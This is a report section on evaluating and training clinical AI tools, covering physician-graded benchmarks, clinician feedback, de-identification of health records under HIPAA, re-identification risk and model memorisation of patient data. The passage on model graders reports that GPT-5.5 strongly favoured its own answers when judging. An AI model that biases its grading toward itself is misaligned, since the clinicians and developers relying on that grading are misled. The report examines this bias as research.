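Physicians don't always agree on what a reply should contain. OpenAI published a smaller version of HealthBench, called HealthBench Consensus, that includes a criterion only if most of the physicians who considered it thought it suited the conversation. This makes the test more reliable but removes points on which good doctors disagree.

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), who built a collection of 35 medical tests called MedHELM, argue that HealthBench rewards exhaustive, cautious replies, which suit a chatbot that advises patients without supervision. A doctor who wants help with a note or an order may prefer something shorter. HealthBench has also become less useful for comparing models. InclusionMed left it out of its index after finding that eight models of very different strength scored similarly.

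*HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), the successor to HealthBench, starts from conversations that physicians had with ChatGPT for Clinicians. OpenAI chose 525 examples from a pool of 15,079, and three or more physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each one in three phases. The conversations are closer to clinical work than HealthBench's, but they are not a random sample of it. In about a third of them, physicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail. OpenAI also oversampled examples that were difficult for its recent models, to about 3.5 times their natural rate.

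This selection suits feedback for training, because a model learns little from requests it already handles well. Because of the selection, a score of 60 does not imply that a model fails 40% of everyday requests. At launch, OpenAI's best system scored 59.0 and physicians scored 43.7, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. The physicians worked in their own specialties with unlimited time and web access, but they may not have known which criteria the rubrics contained.

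Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used questions that doctors had asked during their work. The questions came from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, which removed identifying details and rewrote the questions. For 620 of them, physicians in the matching specialty compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general models. The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons, scoring each on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness.

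The median comparison took 127 seconds. If the mean was similar, the whole dataset required about 41 hours of physicians' time, worth roughly $7,000 at $170 an hour. That is cheap, but two minutes is a short time to read two answers and judge them in five ways.

The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five qualities. On accuracy, its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points, but by only 14.1 points on a sample of HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence emailed the surveys and supplied the main set of questions, which came from its own users and probably suit a product built for them. Feedback from one product's users may therefore be a poor basis for training or judging a model that other clinicians will use.

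### How closely model graders match physicians

Rubrics and reference answers save clinicians' time only if a model can apply them properly. Bedi and colleagues had three models score 56 answers and compared the results with clinicians' scores. The models' agreement with clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, while agreement between clinicians averaged 0.43. They concluded that the models could stand in for clinicians, but the 95% confidence interval for the models ran from 0.10 to 0.69, which is too wide to establish that the models agree with clinicians as well as clinicians agree with each other.

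Feng and colleagues had much less success without rubrics. They asked three models to make the same comparisons as the physicians, then ranked the four systems by each model's choices. The average Kendall's tau with the physicians' ranking was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three models gave −0.07. Chance could easily lower these figures, because four systems give only six pairs to put in order and physicians rated two of the systems almost equally for accuracy. The models mostly agreed with physicians about which system was best.

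GPT-5.5 prefers its own answers, so GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model that grades HealthBench Professional, may also favor OpenAI's models. In the InclusionMed results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the ten leading models in all six named specialties on HealthBench Professional, but came seventh on PhysicianBench. A biased grader could explain the difference, but the tasks are also very different. OpenAI also turns its physicians' feedback into rubrics, so its models may have learned what such rubrics reward. Regrading the same responses with another company's model would help show whether the grader is biased.

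### Ratings and edits during care

Clinicians who use an AI tool at work have already read the relevant part of the record, or at least know the patient, so rating a response takes them little extra time. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a chat tool built into the EHR at an academic medical centre. Each response had thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons and a space for comments below it. Between September 2025 and April 2026, users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. After the researchers removed follow-up questions, incomplete entries and their own tests, 878 ratings remained.

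These ratings came from an unrepresentative group of users. Residents (doctors in specialist training) used the tool often but rarely rated it, while registered nurses were much more likely to rate it. Users in primary care departments and inpatient units also gave more ratings than users elsewhere.

In the final 19 weeks of the study, users rejected 39% of the responses they rated. This is a poor measure of the tool's overall quality because users may be more likely to rate responses that disappoint them. If they were nearly six times as likely to rate a disappointing response as any other, 39% of ratings would be rejections even if only 10% of all responses disappointed them.

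Ratings also differed by the rater's job. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 responses they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The combined rejection rate was 20%, which is far from either group's own rate. One physician complained that a summary had left out a pacemaker, earlier stents and the reason for the patient's admission. Nurse practitioners may have rejected fewer responses because they needed only an overview or asked easier questions.

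Unell and colleagues trained a simple model to predict, before the tool answered, whether the user would reject its response. The model's score is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen rejected response a higher risk of rejection than a randomly chosen accepted one, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.618 using only the text of the request, and 0.719 when it was also given the user's type of job and department and which language model would answer. Then removing the request text lowered the score only slightly. A reward model trained on such clicks could therefore learn much more about who was clicking than about medicine.

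A hospital could reduce the bias by asking users to rate a random sample of these interactions. A 2% sample would have produced about 1,500 requests. If users had answered 60%, the hospital would have had about 900 ratings, slightly more than the 878 in the study, from a much more representative group. The requests would interrupt people at work, though, and a clinician in a hurry might click anything to close one.

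Surveys have other problems. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports on a survey of 100 users of a record-search tool called Scout. Most were enthusiastic, and two thirds expected it to reduce their burnout. But they all had early access to the tool, so they may have been unusually keen on it. The researchers also did not link their answers to logs of how they used Scout. Such a survey can help a hospital decide whether to keep a product, but a developer can't use it to work out which responses to change.

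Edits are potentially more useful than ratings. When a doctor corrects a software-drafted note before signing it, the final note is a demonstration, and the two versions form a preference pair. If the doctor changes "no chest pain" to "chest pain when climbing stairs", for example, the edit shows both the mistake and the right answer. But a doctor may shorten a paragraph only out of personal taste, and a draft signed without being read looks the same as one that needed no changes.

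Collecting a reason for each change would make the data much better. While preparing its tasks, *PhysicianBench* (2026) had physicians compare the text before and after every proposed edit, approve or reject the change, and explain why. They did this as a separate job, however, and a doctor with patients waiting is unlikely to explain 20 edits to one note. A hospital might ask about one edit a day, or pay someone to review a sample of edits later.

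Developers can't always train on this feedback. OpenAI has promised not to train on hospitals' content or on conversations in ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*.

### What to do when clinicians disagree

In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians who compared the same pair of answers agreed between 74% and 77% of the time, depending on the quality they were judging. Some of this agreement was luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

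κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters agree on 75% of cases and would agree on 64% by chance, kappa is 0.11 / 0.36, or about 0.31. Feng and colleagues used a version that gives partial credit for near misses and found values from 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the qualities. They call this moderate to high, which overstates the agreement. For verifiability, or how easily a reader could check the answer, kappa was only 0.09. Two thirds of the physicians were assigned answers without citations, so many of them had little basis for judging verifiability.

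Disagreement limits what a reward model can learn. Suppose 70% of physicians prefer response a to response b. With the loss function used for InstructGPT, a reward model that scores the two equally has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The best possible model gives a a lead of ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 points, and its loss is still

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61.

Perfect knowledge of physicians' preferences therefore reduces the loss by only 12%. If 95% of physicians preferred a, the reduction would be 71%. The model learns less from pairs on which physicians disagree, and a developer needs many more such pairs to tell a real preference from chance.

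The usual remedy is to ask several people and take the majority view. Suppose every pair has one right answer and each physician independently finds it with probability p. Two physicians then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 75% agreement implies that p is about 0.85, and a majority of three would be right about 94% of the time. With money for 3,000 judgements, a developer could have 3,000 pairs labelled once each, with about 15% of the labels wrong, or 1,000 pairs labelled by three physicians each, with about 6% wrong. The larger set may well be better for training, because random errors partly cancel out over many examples. The smaller set is usually better for a test, because each wrong label counts against a good model.

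This calculation fails when clinicians disagree for good reasons. A cardiologist and a nurse practitioner may need different summaries of the same record, and a vote would favour the larger group, as with the American raters in the earlier example. If the prompt includes the reader's role, a developer can keep both answers. A rubric can also allow for both by requiring the same facts for everyone but different amounts of detail. MedAlign has only one written answer per instruction, so an automatic metric may give a low score to a response that takes a different but sound approach.

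Raters may also differ only in strictness. Basu had one physician check the model grader by a lenient standard and another by a strict one. Clearer instructions about what counts as correct might remove that difference, but more votes would not.

In adjudication, clinicians discuss or review a disputed case until they settle on one answer. PhysicianBench included only tasks that a panel of 11 physicians fully approved after repeated review. Adjudication catches mistakes that a vote would miss, since one physician may have noticed a drug interaction that the others overlooked. But it takes more time than voting, and a confident or senior colleague may persuade the others to accept a wrong answer.

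A project should keep each clinician's original judgement, whichever method it uses to collect feedback. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) pools 9,217 physician scores for 5,250 entries from seven earlier studies, and combines them into one score where several physicians judged the same entry. An average score of 5 out of 10 could come from two physicians who found an answer mediocre, or from one who found it excellent and another who found it dangerous. A developer who can see the separate scores can send an answer they disagreed on to a third physician before training on it.

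## How is clinicians' feedback de-identified, and how well does that work?

A project that keeps each clinician's scores holds information about clinicians as well as patients. Before sharing this information, the project has to de-identify it by removing or altering details so that nobody can reasonably tie it to a person. Most of these details come from the patient's record, which contains names, dates, addresses and phone numbers, often including those of relatives. But clinicians may also type a patient's name into an instruction, copy a date from the record into an answer, or add a comment such as "he's the mayor's brother" to a thumbs-down rating. MedAlign avoided part of the problem by having clinicians write instructions without opening a record.

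Feedback can also identify the clinician who gave it. A rating may include a user name, and in a small department the label "nurse practitioner, cardiology" may fit only one person. Colleagues might recognise a clinician by their favourite abbreviations.

### The legal routes

The main US rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle health data for them. Guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes two ways to de-identify a record, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination.

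Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
- dates, except the year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses (five kinds)
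- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers (five kinds)
- vehicle and device identifiers (two kinds)
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs (two kinds)
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient. If a note describes someone as a former president of the state university, the hospital has to remove that too. But having read studies about re-identifying patients does not count as "actual knowledge". The rules apply equally to free text, though ambiguous details can sometimes stay. In an example from HHS, an intake note contains only the words "Newark, NJ", which may stay because nobody can tell whether the patient lives there.

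Safe Harbor does not require hospitals to remove clinicians' names. A project that promises its contributors anonymity therefore has to arrange that itself.

Expert Determination is more flexible. Someone with suitable statistical training assesses whether the intended recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and documents the analysis. If the risk is very small, the hospital may keep details that Safe Harbor would remove, such as exact dates. HHS acknowledges that both routes leave a risk that is very small but "not zero". Once a hospital has followed either one, HIPAA no longer restricts what the hospital does with the data or requires an agreement with the recipient.

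A limited data set is a third option, though it does not count as de-identified. It omits names and other direct identifiers but may keep dates, towns and ZIP codes. Hospitals can share it only for research, public health or healthcare operations, and the recipient must sign a data use agreement. Real dates would be valuable for training, but a commercial developer would have to show that its work fits one of those purposes.

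European law is stricter about what counts as anonymous. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, explain that in the UK and EU, de-identified records normally remain personal data, which the law protects. Data falls outside the law only if identification is unlikely by any means someone might reasonably use. So a file that an American hospital may legally give away could still need a lawful basis and safeguards in Europe.

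### De-identifying one example

A typical pipeline detects identifiers, replaces them, has a person check the result, and then either releases the data or keeps it in a secure system. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) describes an open-source tool from Stanford that does detection and replacement separately. A model marks each identifier and labels its type, and the tool stores these marks before changing any text so that a person can inspect them.

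The second stage uses a secret key to choose realistic substitutes. The same name always gets the same substitute under one key, which lets researchers follow a patient or doctor from note to note without a table of real and false names that somebody could steal. Each patient's dates move by a fixed number of days, k. Intervals don't change, because

(second date + k) − (first date + k) = second date − first date.

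The scheme can give different names the same substitute, which could make two doctors look like one. In a test with 20,000 different names, 3.3% shared a substitute with another name. The tool also encrypts record numbers, but HHS states that codes derived from protected information must generally be removed under Safe Harbor. A hospital that wants to release the encrypted numbers may therefore need an expert's approval.

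The example below is invented. In the last column, the tool has moved every date back by 23 days.

| | Original | Identifiers blanked | Identifiers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Has Walter Parkes had three months of warfarin yet? | Has [name] had three months of warfarin yet? | Has Leonard Voss had three months of warfarin yet? |
| Record | Walter Parkes, 91, worked at the vermiculite mine in Libby, Montana. Parkinson's disease. Clot in left leg, warfarin started 15 January 2026. Seen 2 April 2026: breathless on stairs. | [name], [age], worked at the vermiculite mine in [place], Montana. [name]'s disease. Clot in left leg, warfarin started [date]. Seen [date]: breathless on stairs. | Leonard Voss, 90 or older, worked at the vermiculite mine in Carrow, Montana. Hobson's disease. Clot in left leg, warfarin started 23 December 2025. Seen 10 March 2026: breathless on stairs. |
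| Answer | No. He has had 11 weeks, and three months will be up on 15 April. | No. He has had 11 weeks, and three months will be up on [date]. | No. He has had 11 weeks, and three months will be up on 23 March. |

The blanked version is a bad training example because the answer still gives 11 weeks, but the record no longer contains the dates needed to calculate that. A model trained on it learns to make up numbers. The version with substitutes preserves the calculation only if the tool treats the instruction, record and answer as belonging to one patient. If the tool shifted the answer's date by a different amount, the clinician's correct answer would become wrong.

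In both versions, the tool also mistook "Parkinson" for a person's name and removed it. Parkinson's disease makes falls more likely, which matters for someone taking a drug that increases bleeding. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues point out in *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) that standard accuracy scores penalize this mistake no more than deleting "the". An existing measure of lost meaning compares the diagnosis codes a model predicts before and after de-identification. It would probably detect the missing disease, but it tends to miss changes to a patient's job or family history.

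The patient's job is harder to de-identify. The tool changed the town's name, but "vermiculite mine" and "Montana" together still point to Libby. A careful reviewer might therefore shorten "vermiculite mine" to "a mine". This would protect the patient better but remove the clue to the diagnosis, since Libby's vermiculite contained asbestos, which might explain why the patient is breathless.

Human reviewers also miss identifiers. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) cites an earlier study in which 14 clinicians looked for identifiers in 130 notes. The least successful clinician found 63% of them and the most successful found 94%. Reviewers should work on the original notes with the detected identifiers marked, because once those are replaced with realistic substitutes, reviewers can't tell a real name that was missed from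 a substitute.

### How many identifiers the tools find

Researchers usually report a tool's recall, the share of identifiers it finds, and its precision, the share of its removals that really were identifiers. A tool with low recall exposes patients, and it damages the notes if its precision is low.

*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) combined fixed rules, a model trained on clinical notes and a general language model, all running on one workstation. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 100 notes about children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital. Aghakasiri and colleagues tested Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, on Canadian referral letters and American discharge summaries.

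| Tool | Notes | Recall | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three detectors combined | Nursing notes | 98.9% | 54.3% | Burkin |
| Three detectors combined | Discharge summaries | 95.3% | 95.9% | Burkin |
| Stanford/Penn, a trained model | Nursing notes | 96.1% | 63.6% | Burkin |
| Stanford/Penn, a trained model | Discharge summaries | 73.8% | 98.3% | Burkin |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Children's cancer notes | 96.0% | 88.3% | Palacios and colleagues |
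| Llama 3.3 | Referral letters | 99% | 75% | Aghakasiri and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 | Discharge summaries | 94% | 73% | Aghakasiri and colleagues |
| TIDE 2.0 | Notes from Stanford | 88% | 88% | Posada and colleagues |
| TIDE 2.0 | Notes from another institution | 77% | 87% | Posada and colleagues |

These figures don't give a fair ranking of the tools. Burkin counted an identifier as found if the tool touched any part of it, while Posada and colleagues required an 80% overlap. TIDE 2.0 scores higher on a more lenient measure, catching 99% of identifying characters in Stanford's notes and 95% in the others. The discharge summaries in Burkin also had invented identifiers in place of the originals, and nearly all of Stanford/Penn's misses were invented names with little context.

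Accuracy, the share of all words that a tool handles correctly, is even less informative. In the survey by Aghakasiri and colleagues, GPT-4 had 99% accuracy in one study but only 83% recall. Most words in a note aren't identifiers, so a tool can score well by leaving most of the text unchanged.

Detectors with low precision can still leave most harmless text intact. Nearly half of what the combined detectors removed from nursing notes was harmless, but that was less than 1% of all the harmless text, because the notes contained so few identifiers.

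The answer keys used to measure recall can also be incomplete. In Texas, the language models removed terms that the human annotators had not marked, such as the abbreviation "TCH" and the names of hospital buildings. An expert checked 49 of these removals and agreed with all of them. After Palacios and colleagues added 227 such identifiers to the answer key for the ten notes with the most disagreement, the recall of Sonnet 4.6 with a standard prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. A prompt that named the hospital's local identifiers raised it to 98.0%. The average effect is probably smaller, since other notes had fewer disagreements. Still, a hospital should set up its tool to recognize local abbreviations and test it on its own notes.

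Asking a language model to check its own work is a poor substitute for this. When Burkin had the model recheck the text it had marked as identifying, the model wrongly dismissed about a quarter of the true identifiers.

### What 99% recall leaves behind

Suppose a tool has 99% recall and each of 1,000 notes contains 20 identifiers. The number left is

1,000 × 20 × (1 − 0.99) = 200.

If every identifier has the same independent chance of escaping, the share of notes that keep at least one is

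1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

Errors aren't independent, because a tool that doesn't recognise a clinic's name may miss it every time it appears. If the 200 missed identifiers were grouped four to a note, they would affect only 50 notes, or 5%, but each of those notes would reveal more.

The length of the text matters at least as much as the tool's recall. The 1,307 nursing notes in Burkin contained 889 identifiers, and the combined detectors missed ten, so fewer than 1% of the notes still contained one. The 494 discharge summaries averaged 59 identifiers each, and the same detectors missed an average of 2.8 per summary. Requests like MedAlign's require a patient's whole record. If that record has 100 notes with 20 identifiers each, a tool with 99% recall will miss about 20 identifiers per patient, and almost every record will still contain at least one.

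Most of these leftover details would not identify anyone on their own, since many are parts of dates or common first names. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, a study at a UK hospital group, acknowledges that its accuracy scores do not measure the risk of re-identification, which also depends on how unusual the remaining text is.

### Recognising patients from what remains

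A note can help identify a patient even after a tool has removed every identifier. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested this with 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They removed identifiers with Philter, a widely used tool, and trained a small language model on notes from 80% of the patients to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, neighbourhood, area income (richer or poorer) and insurance type (public or private), and the note's year and month.

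They then simulated an attack on about 17,000 other patients. The attacker predicts the six facts, finds everyone in a database who matches, and picks one person at random. The chance of success is

P(patient is in the matching group) × 1 / (size of the group).

For example, an attacker with a 34% chance of finding the right group of 100 people has a 0.34% chance of picking the right person. The best attack achieved this overall rate, about 37 times the best result from guessing the most common answer for each fact (0.0091%). At that rate, an attacker would correctly identify about 58 of the 17,000 patients, but would not know which ones.

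The study also tested how well different parts of a note predict a patient's neighbourhood, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. The diagnosis alone scored 58.6, the de-identified note 78.4 and the original note 82.8. Jiang and colleagues conclude that medical content can reveal who a patient is, so better redaction cannot fully solve the problem. The diagnosis score supports this, but it is only 8.6 points above guessing. The de-identified note may have scored much higher partly because Philter missed some place names, since it found only 91% of identifiers in Burkin's nursing notes.

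The experiment doesn't support the paper's warning that a 0.34% risk would expose over 800,000 urban Americans, because the chance of picking the right person falls as the matching group grows. With ten times as many patients and the same mix of people, the group of 100 would become 1,000, and the attacker's chance would drop to 0.034%. The attacker also had notes with known answers to train on and a complete list of patients, which few outsiders would have. Jiang and colleagues reply that a real attacker could search social media and use a far stronger model. That is plausible, especially for patients with rare histories, but they did not test it.

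News reports can make it much easier to re-identify patients. Palacios and colleagues cite an older study of hospital data from Washington State. The data included each patient's hospital, diagnosis and doctor, but no names or addresses. A researcher used news stories to correctly match 35 of 81 named people to their records.

### Patient text inside a tuned model

Training can also expose patients' details, because a model may memorise parts of its examples. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospital system. They deliberately left the identifiers in. After tuning, the model's first suggestion was correct for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6%.

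The researchers then gave the model the opening of each training record and let it continue. With the first 50 tokens, 2.3% of its responses contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original. With the first 500 tokens, 28.2% did, compared with 7.2% before tuning. Across 10,000 responses, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information, including 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

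A manual review of 200 responses that overlapped substantially with the records found 98 more sensitive details, such as histories of alcohol use, family relationships and unusual treatments. Most of these would remain after Safe Harbor de-identification, which removes identifiers but leaves the medical history.

Stopping the training early would not have solved the problem. In a similar medical model, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

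These numbers overstate the danger to a typical patient. An attacker using this method needs the start of the patient's record, and some of the ages and dates could be correct by chance. De-identification would also leave far fewer real identifiers to extract. If a tool with 99% recall had first replaced the identifiers with false ones, and the model had memorised real and false ones equally often, only about 32 of the 3,192 would have been real. But the model could still have repeated an unusual medical history word for word.

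### The argument for controlled release

Ford and colleagues argue that de-identification should be only one of several protections. In the UK, researchers usually work on clinical text inside a secure data environment, a computer system that the data's owner controls. They need training and an approved project, and they can't bring in other datasets to match against the records. Staff check results before the results leave the system. Ford and colleagues compare this to a reference library, where readers can use the books but can't take them home.

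They estimate the risk from a missed identifier as

P(tool misses it) × P(attacker recognises it among the substitutes) × P(attacker gets access).

The best tools reduce the first term to about 1% to 3%. Two studies found that even clinicians reading their own altered notes could almost never spot a real identifier among the false ones. Vetting makes access difficult. If each of the three terms were 1%, their product would be one in a million.

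The history of actual attacks is also reassuring. Ford and colleagues cite a review that found only six published attacks on de-identified health data, none involving clinical text. Only one targeted data de-identified to a recognised standard, and it identified 0.013% of patients. Another study looked at more than 90 million US health records hacked or leaked between 2019 and 2021 and found no case of anyone using them to identify or harm a patient.

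This is a good case for letting vetted researchers use the records, but it has gaps. Victims of identity theft rarely learn where the thief got their details, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that no harm occurred. The formula does not cover patients whom someone recognises from their medical history. Some of the researchers also work for organisations that run such systems, including Akrivia Health.

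Secure environments are better suited to producing statistics than to training a model. Staff can read a table of results before releasing it, but they can't read billions of model parameters to see whether they encode a patient's history. They can test the model by prompting it with the openings of records, as Li and colleagues did, but a different prompt might still reveal something the test missed.

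### Alternatives to releasing records

| Approach | What leaves the hospital | Main privacy risk | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identified records | Altered records | Missed identifiers and recognisable histories | Some clinical meaning is lost |
| Cases invented by clinicians | Invented text | A real patient in thin disguise | Tidier than real records |
| Synthetic records | Text written by a model | Details copied from real patients | Errors and too few rare cases |
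| Tuning inside the hospital | Nothing, if the model stays too | Staff may see memorised text | The hospital needs hardware and expertise |

Invented cases are the simplest to share, and they suit vendors that ban confidential material. They work well for general medical questions but are too tidy to replace real records.

Synthetic records could be longer and messier. A language model writes them, either from a description or after training on real notes. But *Robust Privacy Amidst Innovation with Large Language Models* (2024) found that models given real notes could copy medical record numbers and device identifiers into the synthetic ones. Replacing the real identifiers with false ones first makes such copying mostly harmless, and in that study it often made the synthetic notes more useful than those written from notes with the identifiers blanked out. A developer still has to check that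 the synthetic patients are medically realistic, which takes clinicians' time.

Tuning inside the hospital avoids most of these problems because the developer never receives the text. The Yale results suggest that even a fairly small model can improve this way. The hospital may not need to de-identify anything for its own use, but it should then protect the tuned model as carefully as the records, so that a receptionist who isn't allowed to open a psychiatric note can't get its contents from a chatbot.

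De-identifying the training data anyway would reduce that risk and take little computing. Burkin's language model ran on a workstation with a 16-gigabyte graphics card and took 7.5 seconds per discharge summary, so 10,000 summaries would take about 21 hours. Hospitals can also use a cloud provider, as Palacios and colleagues did, under a contract that requires the provider to follow HIPAA and forbids it to keep the text or train on it.

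For requests about real records, tuning the model locally looks like the best choice for a hospital that can afford the staff. It does little for other hospitals, though, because they can't safely use the model unless someone has checked what it memorised.

### Consent and patients' views

HIPAA doesn't apply to de-identified records, so US hospitals can share them without patients' permission. Ethics boards have often waived consent for research collections too. According to Burkin, they did so for MIMIC, a set of records from a Boston hospital that researchers around the world use to train and test medical models.

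Patients tend to support research on their notes when someone explains it to them. Ford and colleagues describe a UK citizens' jury, a group of people who heard evidence before deciding, that backed sharing clinical text. The jury wanted the public to be told how researchers use the notes, patients to have a role in decisions, and the technology to keep improving. In another study, one patient representative called the failure to use such text an "atrocious waste". Participants elsewhere thought some details, such as the ages of a patient's children, should be shared only when a project needs them.

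People are more wary of companies. Some of those consulted felt that giving companies access to public data would disadvantage everyone, and the NHS has lost public trust by sharing data with commercial partners without consent. People who support a university study of depression may therefore not support selling notes to an AI developer.

Jiang and colleagues want hospitals to tell patients when and how others use their data, and that de-identification lowers the risk without guaranteeing anonymity. UK projects can also respect patients' opt-outs when they extract records. Patients need the chance to refuse before training starts, because a hospital can delete their notes from a dataset at any time but can't easily remove what a finished model has learned from them.

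## How do models tuned on repurposed medical datasets fare against what clinicians ask?

Clinicians' time is expensive and patient records are hard to share, so many developers of medical models have used text written for other purposes, such as exam questions or replies on patient forums. These repurposed datasets are cheap and plentiful, and most contain no hospital records. But they resemble only a small part of what clinicians ask of an AI system that can read a patient's record. On tests that use clinical notes, medically trained models have mostly failed to beat the general models they started from. The choice of data is one of several possible reasons, and no published experiment appears to settle whether it is the cause.

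### How existing text becomes instructions

The best-known source is medical licensing exams. MedQA is a collection of their multiple-choice questions, many of which begin with a short description of a patient, and MedMCQA is a similar collection from India. A developer can use the question and its options as the input and the letter of the right option as the output. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) instead uses the written explanation as the output, because training on "(c)" teaches a model to guess letters. It combined 194,000 rows of exam material from three public sources. Removing duplicates and unusable rows left 168,574 training examples and 3,440 test examples. At the $234 calculated earlier for one answer about a real record, the same number of clinician-written training examples would cost about $39 million.

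In PubMedQA, the model reads a research paper's abstract without its conclusion and answers the question in the paper's title with yes, no or maybe. Experts labelled 1,000 of these questions, and a program generated about 211,000 more, largely by rewording titles that were statements.

ChatDoctor, a 2023 model, was trained on about 100,000 exchanges from a website where patients consult doctors. Each training example has the patient's message as input, the doctor's reply as output, and the same instruction to answer as a doctor would.

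emrQA, from 2018, uses real hospital notes in which experts had already marked drugs, doses and illnesses for other research. A program fills a template such as "What is the dose of [drug]?" with a marked drug and takes the answer from the marked dose. Nazar describes a larger successor, MIMIC-Instr, with 350,000 questions and answers from just over 100 templates, or up to 3,500 per template. GPT-3.5 reworded them to add variety. Another 50,000 come from discharge summaries and are meant to teach clinical reasoning.

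Nazar correctly classes MedQA and PubMedQA as human-created, but people wrote the original text to test students or report research.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) lists the training material of ten medical models. The Med42 models trained on MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, medical flashcards and general questions from the web. Clinical Camel trained on 4,000 MedQA questions, research articles and general chatbot conversations. Meditron, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM instead went through continued pre-training on research articles, with clinical guidelines added for Meditron. OpenBioLLM's developers haven't disclosed its training data.

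### An exam question beside a clinician's request

The exam question below is invented, and the request is the one from MedAlign used earlier.

| | Exam question | Clinician's request |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Which diagnosis is most likely? | Summarize the most recent annual physical with the PCP |
| Input | A 52-year-old woman's blood pressure is 162/98 despite treatment. Her potassium and renin are low and her aldosterone is high. The options are four diseases. | The patient's record, with years of notes, test results and prescriptions |
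| Good answer | Primary aldosteronism | A few accurate lines about the right visit |

The exam question tests whether the model can identify the disease that causes this pattern, and the question's writer has already selected the relevant findings. The summary requires much less medical knowledge, but the model has to do the selecting itself. It must find the right visit among many, ignore text that a doctor copied from an older note, and pick out the findings worth a busy reader's time.

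The inputs also differ greatly in length. If the note from the physical is 800 tokens long, it is about 1% of the length of an average MedAlign record. Clinicians at Stanford can ask questions about a patient's record through a system called ChatEHR, and about 65% of queries came with more than 120,000 tokens of patient data. More than half of the sessions also drew on records from other organisations, according to Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*.

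An exam question always has an answer among its options. *Cross-Stack Validation* describes such questions as self-contained and answerable from the text, unlike real patient presentations. If a clinician asks about a patient's last annual physical and the patient never had one, the right response is to say so. A program can mark an exam answer, but a person has to read a summary because there are many good ways to write one. A response can also be accurate in every detail and still fail because it is two pages long.

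The other sources share some of these differences. A PubMedQA question comes with a short, tidy abstract and needs only a one-word answer. Forum messages are realistically disorganised, but the doctor is advising a patient, usually without having examined them or seen their record. Template questions come closest to what clinicians ask, because they use real notes and require the model to find something in them, but looking up one drug's dose in one note is far easier than explaining how a patient's treatment has changed over five years.

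### What clinicians ask for

The largest published log comes from Scout, the record-search tool at Duke University's health system. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* covers 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users between September 2025 and August 2026. Most examples in the table are paraphrases of real prompts.

| What users asked Scout to do | Share of tasks | Example |
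|---|---|---|
| Summarise or combine information | 40.4% | Summarise the medical history as it relates to sleep medicine |
| Find a documented fact | 15.9% | Why was this patient recently referred to gastroenterology? |
| Draft or rewrite text | 15.7% | Write a section of a discharge summary |
| Judge or work something out | 14.7% | Does this patient meet the entry criteria for a clinical trial? |
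| Fill in a form or table | 10.9% | List the highest and lowest temperatures, with dates |
| Unclear | 2.5% | |

Summarising, finding facts and filling in forms made up 67% of Scout tasks. Finding and summarising information made up nearly the same share of MedAlign's requests, two thirds, although MedAlign's clinicians were imagining an assistant and Duke's were using one. Only 3% of MedAlign's requests concerned a diagnosis. Education, the use most like an exam, was the main purpose of 117 Scout tasks, or 0.1%.

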